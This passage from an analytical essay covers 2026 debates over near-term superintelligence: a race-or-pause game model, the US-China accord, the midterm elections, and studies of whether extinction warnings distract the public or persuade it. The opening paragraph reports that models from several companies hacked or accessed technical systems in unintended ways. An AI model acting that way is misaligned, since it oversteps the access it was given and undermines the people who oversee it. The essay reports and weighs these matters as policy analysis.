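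The accord's wording suggests that recent incidents shaped it more than warnings did. It calls on companies to prevent their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently done. It doesn't include the slowdown that company employees wanted the government to help make possible. The warnings may still have determined when the accord was signed, which was three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. But the signing also came five days after the date set for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping and five weeks before an election, and the order of events doesn't show which of these influenced the timing.

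### Would a pause hand China the lead?

Bessent argues that China would continue if the United States stopped, and that falling behind would be worse than the risks of continuing. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar case after the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. It pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

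One reply to Bessent is that few people want the United States to stop alone. Even the employees' July letter asked only for the tools for a joint slowdown. His objection applies more strongly to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced around the start of September. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause development until a regulator writes rules, but an American law can't bind foreign companies such as Alibaba.

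A second reply is that states do act selfishly, but that this doesn't always lead them to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain it is that superintelligence can be built.

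In a simplified version, the two states are equally capable, winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, racing alone is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40. That is less than 0.5, so a state that trusts its rival to pause does better by pausing too.

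But if the rival races, the state should race too. Assuming the total risk stays at 15%, racing is then worth about −0.03 and pausing −0.45. Both states would prefer a joint pause, but either will race if it expects the other to, as in Conitzer's example of the flammable house. Roussel and colleagues call this a trust game. In their full model, both states pause whatever the other does if the catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if it would be milder.

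The numbers also show that Bessent and his critics may really disagree about the size of the risk. Even if losing the race means losing everything, the temptation to race while the other side pauses depends on that risk.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | How many times worse than winning is good a catastrophe must be for pausing to pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 15% | 2.3 |

An official who thinks the risk is 1% can reasonably want to race when someone who thinks it is 15% would want a treaty, even if they agree completely about China. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% partly because many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave at least 10%, but the median answer to most of its questions was 5%. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

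The model doesn't fully resolve Bessent's worry either. A state that is well ahead may do best to pause while the other races to catch up, which is close to what he fears. The authors argue that agreement is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. But the 2023 open letters and American polls they cite don't show what China's leaders believe, and a joint pause would need their consent.

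### China, Britain and the European Union

Chinese leaders seem to have published few warnings like those from American companies. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026), from a technology commentator's newsletter, compares 14 prominent statements about AI's future, four of them Chinese. Every American forecast of powerful AI fell within ten years, while the Chinese statements gave no dates. All the Western authors except Mark Zuckerberg and the AI researcher Yann LeCun feared losing control of AI.

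Four statements picked by one commentator can't establish what Chinese leaders think. Silence is also weak evidence, because an executive in China who publicly predicted human extinction might get in trouble with the government. Wu's plan shows that at least one Chinese company is openly aiming for superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share the fear, an agreement may be easier to reach than Bessent assumes. The experts CFR surveyed considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding international agreement, although Brandt and Segal think such a deal is unlikely given the two countries' relations.

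Britain's government hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, where 28 signatories backed the Bletchley Declaration. The joint declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and innovation. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes this change in tone as close to the Trump administration's position. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its American counterpart has been renamed twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

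International statements moved away from safety while researchers' timelines shortened. The timing suggests that competition for investment influenced governments more than expert warnings did, though a new American president also pushed them that way. On 2 September 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) still opened with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

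The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, among other duties. The EU therefore already required some of what American companies promised voluntarily in 2026. The European Commission first proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the Act was not a response to the September warnings.

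### What candidates talked about

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates from both parties campaigned on AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, lists their main concerns as job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Extinction is not on the list, although Coxon's warning had brought calls for immediate action from many politicians, as Janssen (2026) reports in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

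Data centres made a better campaign issue because voters could see them and local officials could stop them. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant (2026), *A generative election*. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, found that voters were angry more about a world that seemed to be "spinning faster" than about anything specific AI was doing.

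Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These scores don't show how many members expect AGI soon, since a member can want strict safety rules for chatbots without having a view about superintelligence.

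### Did AI move votes?

Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count, and some commentators said AI contributed to the victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them partly to voters' anxiety about AI. The polls seem to conflict.

| What voters said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI or data centres were the most important issue for their vote (in their own words) | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 0.5% |
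| AI data centres were the country's most important issue | NBC News, October | 3% |
| AI drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | NBC News exit poll | 56% |

A voter can call several issues major factors in their vote but name only one as the most important. For example, a voter who blames a new data centre for a $40 rise in their monthly electricity bill could honestly name the cost of living as their top issue and also call data centres a major factor. Neither answer shows that they would have voted differently without the data centre. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

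Local ballots are much clearer evidence, because voters were deciding only about data centres. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 such contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These results show strong opposition to data centres, but people can oppose them over noise, water or electricity prices without worrying about what AI will be able to do by 2030.

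*It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the issue also mattered nationally. It says that even 3% is a large rise from 2024, when hardly anyone would have named data centres, and that anger about them fed a wider anger about prices. It concedes that Democrats whose advertisements emphasised data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats, but argues that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats little to gain. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new theme, in which case the advertisements didn't cause the weaker results.

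Newsweek reported that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI enthusiasts. That would be evidence of a link between AI enthusiasm and losing only if enthusiasts were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

Campaign spending is a better test because one group backed both parties. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums but can't give directly to candidates, spent $72.3 million. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict regulation and received $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts. Public First, which wants binding safety rules and received $40 million from Anthropic, supported Democrats, who won, and Republicans, most of whom lost.

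The results followed party lines, which suggests that the national swing mattered far more than AI. If support for AI safety had been a large advantage, it should have helped Public First's Republicans as well. There were too few races to rule out a small effect. Two other groups attacked 11 candidates friendly to the AI industry, and all 11 lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a terrible year for the party.

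The most convincing assessment is that AI as an issue decided some local races and ballot measures but not the national result (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption.

### What Congress may do next

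An election can change AI policy even if AI didn't decide the result. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models and how the administration has handled chip exports. It also advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators, so a company that breaks the promises it made in the accord could face trouble.

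Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed safeguards and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a stronger bill in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Democrats may struggle to agree on the details because their new members won in very different places.

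A law of this kind would follow public opinion in one sense. In Cygnal's survey, voters who had hardly considered AI when choosing a candidate still included AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on. But some of the politicians behind it were acting before September. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill about a week before Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter came before the bill, and either could have influenced them.

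Democrats would need about five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him towards the AI industry.

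## Does the focus on near-term superintelligence help or distort public debate?

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked popular discourse and policy conversations about AI" that September. Sinha counts at least one such episode a year since the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and thinks panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both misdirect public concern. Other critics suspect the warnings help companies raise money, or fear that a wrong predicted date will discredit everyone who gave it. Those who issue the warnings reply that the public must hear the arguments while there is still time to act, which assumes that arguments about AI risk change minds.

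### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. Critics who take this view worry more about deepfake pornography, misinformation and algorithms that make biased decisions.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi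 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every subject.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
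|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36* (Study 2) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42* (Study 2) | +0.11* |

(*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.)

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The effect was 0.25, the same as if a quarter of readers had each moved up one point, though a ten-point version of the question gave weaker evidence of an increase. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall consistently, and people still rated those harms as more likely than existential ones.

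The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, which is in the direction critics would predict and narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found no such effect, so chance is a plausible explanation. But Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every statement, whereas people in Study 2 rated one from each category. The experiments therefore give good evidence against a large distraction effect and weaker evidence against a small one. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, telling the University of Zurich that debate about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less watchful for current ones.

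An experiment on individuals also can't show what happens in a newsroom or a legislature. A reader can raise both ratings at once, but an editor with only one AI reporter has to choose which stories to cover. If the reporter spends a week on a resignation at Anthropic, nobody at the newspaper investigates the software that wrongly stops people's benefits, even if the editor thinks the software matters as much as ever. A committee with time for six hearings has the same problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

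Comparing the number of news stories and hearings about a topic such as biased algorithms before and after September 2026 would be a better test of distraction. The midterm campaigns are some evidence against it, because two months after Jacob Coxon's warning the candidates were talking mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. But voters already cared about these issues. Harms to small groups, such as people whom a benefits algorithm treats unfairly, may be easier to push aside.

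### Who gains from predicting superintelligence?

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Some politicians had similar suspicions. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, and the White House's AI adviser David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

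The sociology of expectations offers a less personal version of this criticism. Since the 1990s, sociologists such as Harro van Lente have studied the effects of promises about a technology before anyone knows whether they are true. A promise attracts money and recruits. The people who receive the money then have to set targets that match the promise, and rivals start their own projects because they fear being left behind, so a promise can help make itself true. For example, Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip companies later used his prediction as a schedule for their research.

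On this theory, a warning about AI can attract investment. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone also implies that it will be extremely powerful, and an investor may act only on the second claim. This can happen even if the speaker is honest and the prediction is true.

Warnings from people who lose their jobs by speaking out are a good test of the simplest self-interest argument, and they mostly contradict it. Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving, so a wish to get rich is a poor explanation for his warnings. He did gain a worldwide audience, however, and no resignation can rule out a desire for status. His resignation also doesn't test the sociological theory, which is about how other people respond. If his posts made investors keener to buy Anthropic's shares, they helped the company despite his own loss, but showing this would require evidence of why investors bought.

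It is also unclear whether talk of extinction brings in much investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the surge of investment, which then increased concern about extinction. The order of events fits, since ChatGPT came out four months before the first famous open letter. AI companies also now earn large revenues from products that people use. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, contrasts them with Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company sold a technology that didn't work. Expectations probably matter most for spending beyond these revenues, such as on data centres for models that don't exist yet.

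Cal Newport, the critic who coined "doom trolling", argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that the prediction of superintelligence has no basis, because nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible. He says companies get around this by claiming that their models will work out how to build it, an idea that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. The idea's age is not evidence against it, though, and METR found two months later that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that the first part of this process has begun.

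A commercial motive does not make a forecast wrong. In Todd's scoring, company leaders did better than superforecasters, who had no product to sell. That record covers only about 18 months and provides little evidence about superintelligence.

### Do short timelines lead to bad policy?

The best-known alternative to policy built on short timelines comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. In their newsletter of the same name, they argue that many steps separate a new ability from its effect on society: companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. In their view, benefits and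 harms arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene and the speed of laboratory progress matters less.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that misuse is a harder case for this argument, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

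Their main objection is that such measures would delay AI only briefly. Treaties can limit nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, but AI doesn't depend on a physical material that is similarly hard to get. They also think models that anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best. A government that wanted a longer delay would need more and more control over what researchers may publish. Governments have overreached like this before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted encryption software, though encryption later made online banking possible.

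Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Schools, hospitals and power grid operators could use AI to find their own security holes, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2050.

But building resilience is slow because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the two authors admit that the US government is bad at all of this. Restricting a model can take just one order, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If timelines are short, resilience, the approach the authors prefer, is therefore most likely to come too late.

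The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, disagrees with them about what AI will be able to overcome. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce AI so capable that today's judgements about what it can't do will no longer hold. Anyone who believes this has reason to act before the evidence is complete. The economist Anton Korinek has likewise warned that waiting for certainty means acting too late.

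People can cite the prospect of superintelligence to argue for a slowdown or for a race. Axios' *First look* describes the group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China would verify. Donald Trump drew the opposite conclusion in September, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha reports. Trump uses that term for all AI, but his speech still shows how easily the idea of a decisive technology can become an argument for building it first, with the kind of haste that the forecasters fear.

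Narayanan's own position has changed. In 2025, he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they barely discussed it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In late September, he called fully automated recursive self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a model uses, because it could remove the points at which people oversee the work. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, but his view on regulation is now close to that of the company employees who wrote *Pacing the Frontier*.

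In the same September note, Narayanan argued that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release new versions only moderately faster. METR's November assessment is evidence against applying this argument to AI research, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the assessment but points out that it covers only AI research. The assessment can't show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect.

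The case for some policies doesn't depend on who is right. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan are unsure how much automated research would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be, but they think the possibility is serious enough to justify some preparation. Williams is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will change the world more slowly and less drastically than believers expect. Because none of those arguments is conclusive, he wants governments to take seriously the chance that the believers are right.

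### What happened when the *AI 2027* dates moved

Forecasts can also damage the cause they are meant to serve. When the *AI 2027* team gave later dates in the winter of 2025–26, critics treated the change as a retraction. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted an expert who thought people were starting to recognise the "enormous inertia in the real world".

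Some of the apparent delay came from a statistical mistake. The AI Futures Project replied that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was already 2031 when the scenario came out, so comparing 2027 with 2031 would have shown a four-year delay even though his forecast hadn't changed. Lifland did then move his median to a later year, so part of the delay was real. The group, which had put a single year in the scenario's title, conceded that the mistake was easy to make because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

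The loss of credibility seems to have been temporary, at least in Washington. By July, Axios was describing the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. Platformer reported that a new frontier model had made officials reconsider, which suggests they paid more attention to what AI could do than to the forecasters' record.

In November, Lifland and colleagues returned to 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This is a riskier commitment than the original scenario, whose title gave only their most likely single year, not a date by which they thought AGI probable. If 2027 passes with neither a Superhuman AI Researcher nor a deliberate slowdown, critics will have a much stronger case than they had in January.

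Warnings that give a probability have a different problem. If Evan Hubinger is exactly right that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, there is a 90% chance that humanity survives, and many people will then remember the warning as a false alarm.

### Do arguments change minds?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He gave a 13-minute talk, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Questions from the audience followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

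About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, although most of them (54) chose the same bracket both times.

This audience was far from typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. People answering the Harvard survey were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers, but people who attend a talk with that title are probably also more worried than most.

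| How much people had already heard | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

Newcomers' answers changed the most, and their confidence in them also rose the most. They may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or been less able to spot weak ones. The experts' answers don't show which explanation is right, because only two of the ten changed.

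The study had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their answers because they felt the speaker expected it. Another 40 people took only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took that survey would be about four points instead of six. One of the study's two authors also did the persuading.

Random assignment solves some of these problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, who each read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "we can always just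 turn off our AIs if they behave badly". None of the texts changed their views significantly.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Its result still counts against Field's own suggestion that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 41% of people who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew more. But people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, which would produce the same pattern even if reading about it persuaded nobody.

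The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi remain the best evidence that messages about extinction can influence ordinary people, but the effect was small. Hoes and Gilardi measured it right after people read the headlines, so it may not have lasted.

Messages about job losses, relationships or mental health may raise more concern about AI than warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a group that includes campaigners, reached this conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained political action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Ten months later, Coxon's warning of extinction reached an unexpectedly large audience, but by the end of October American voters were again ranking the economy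 and healthcare first.
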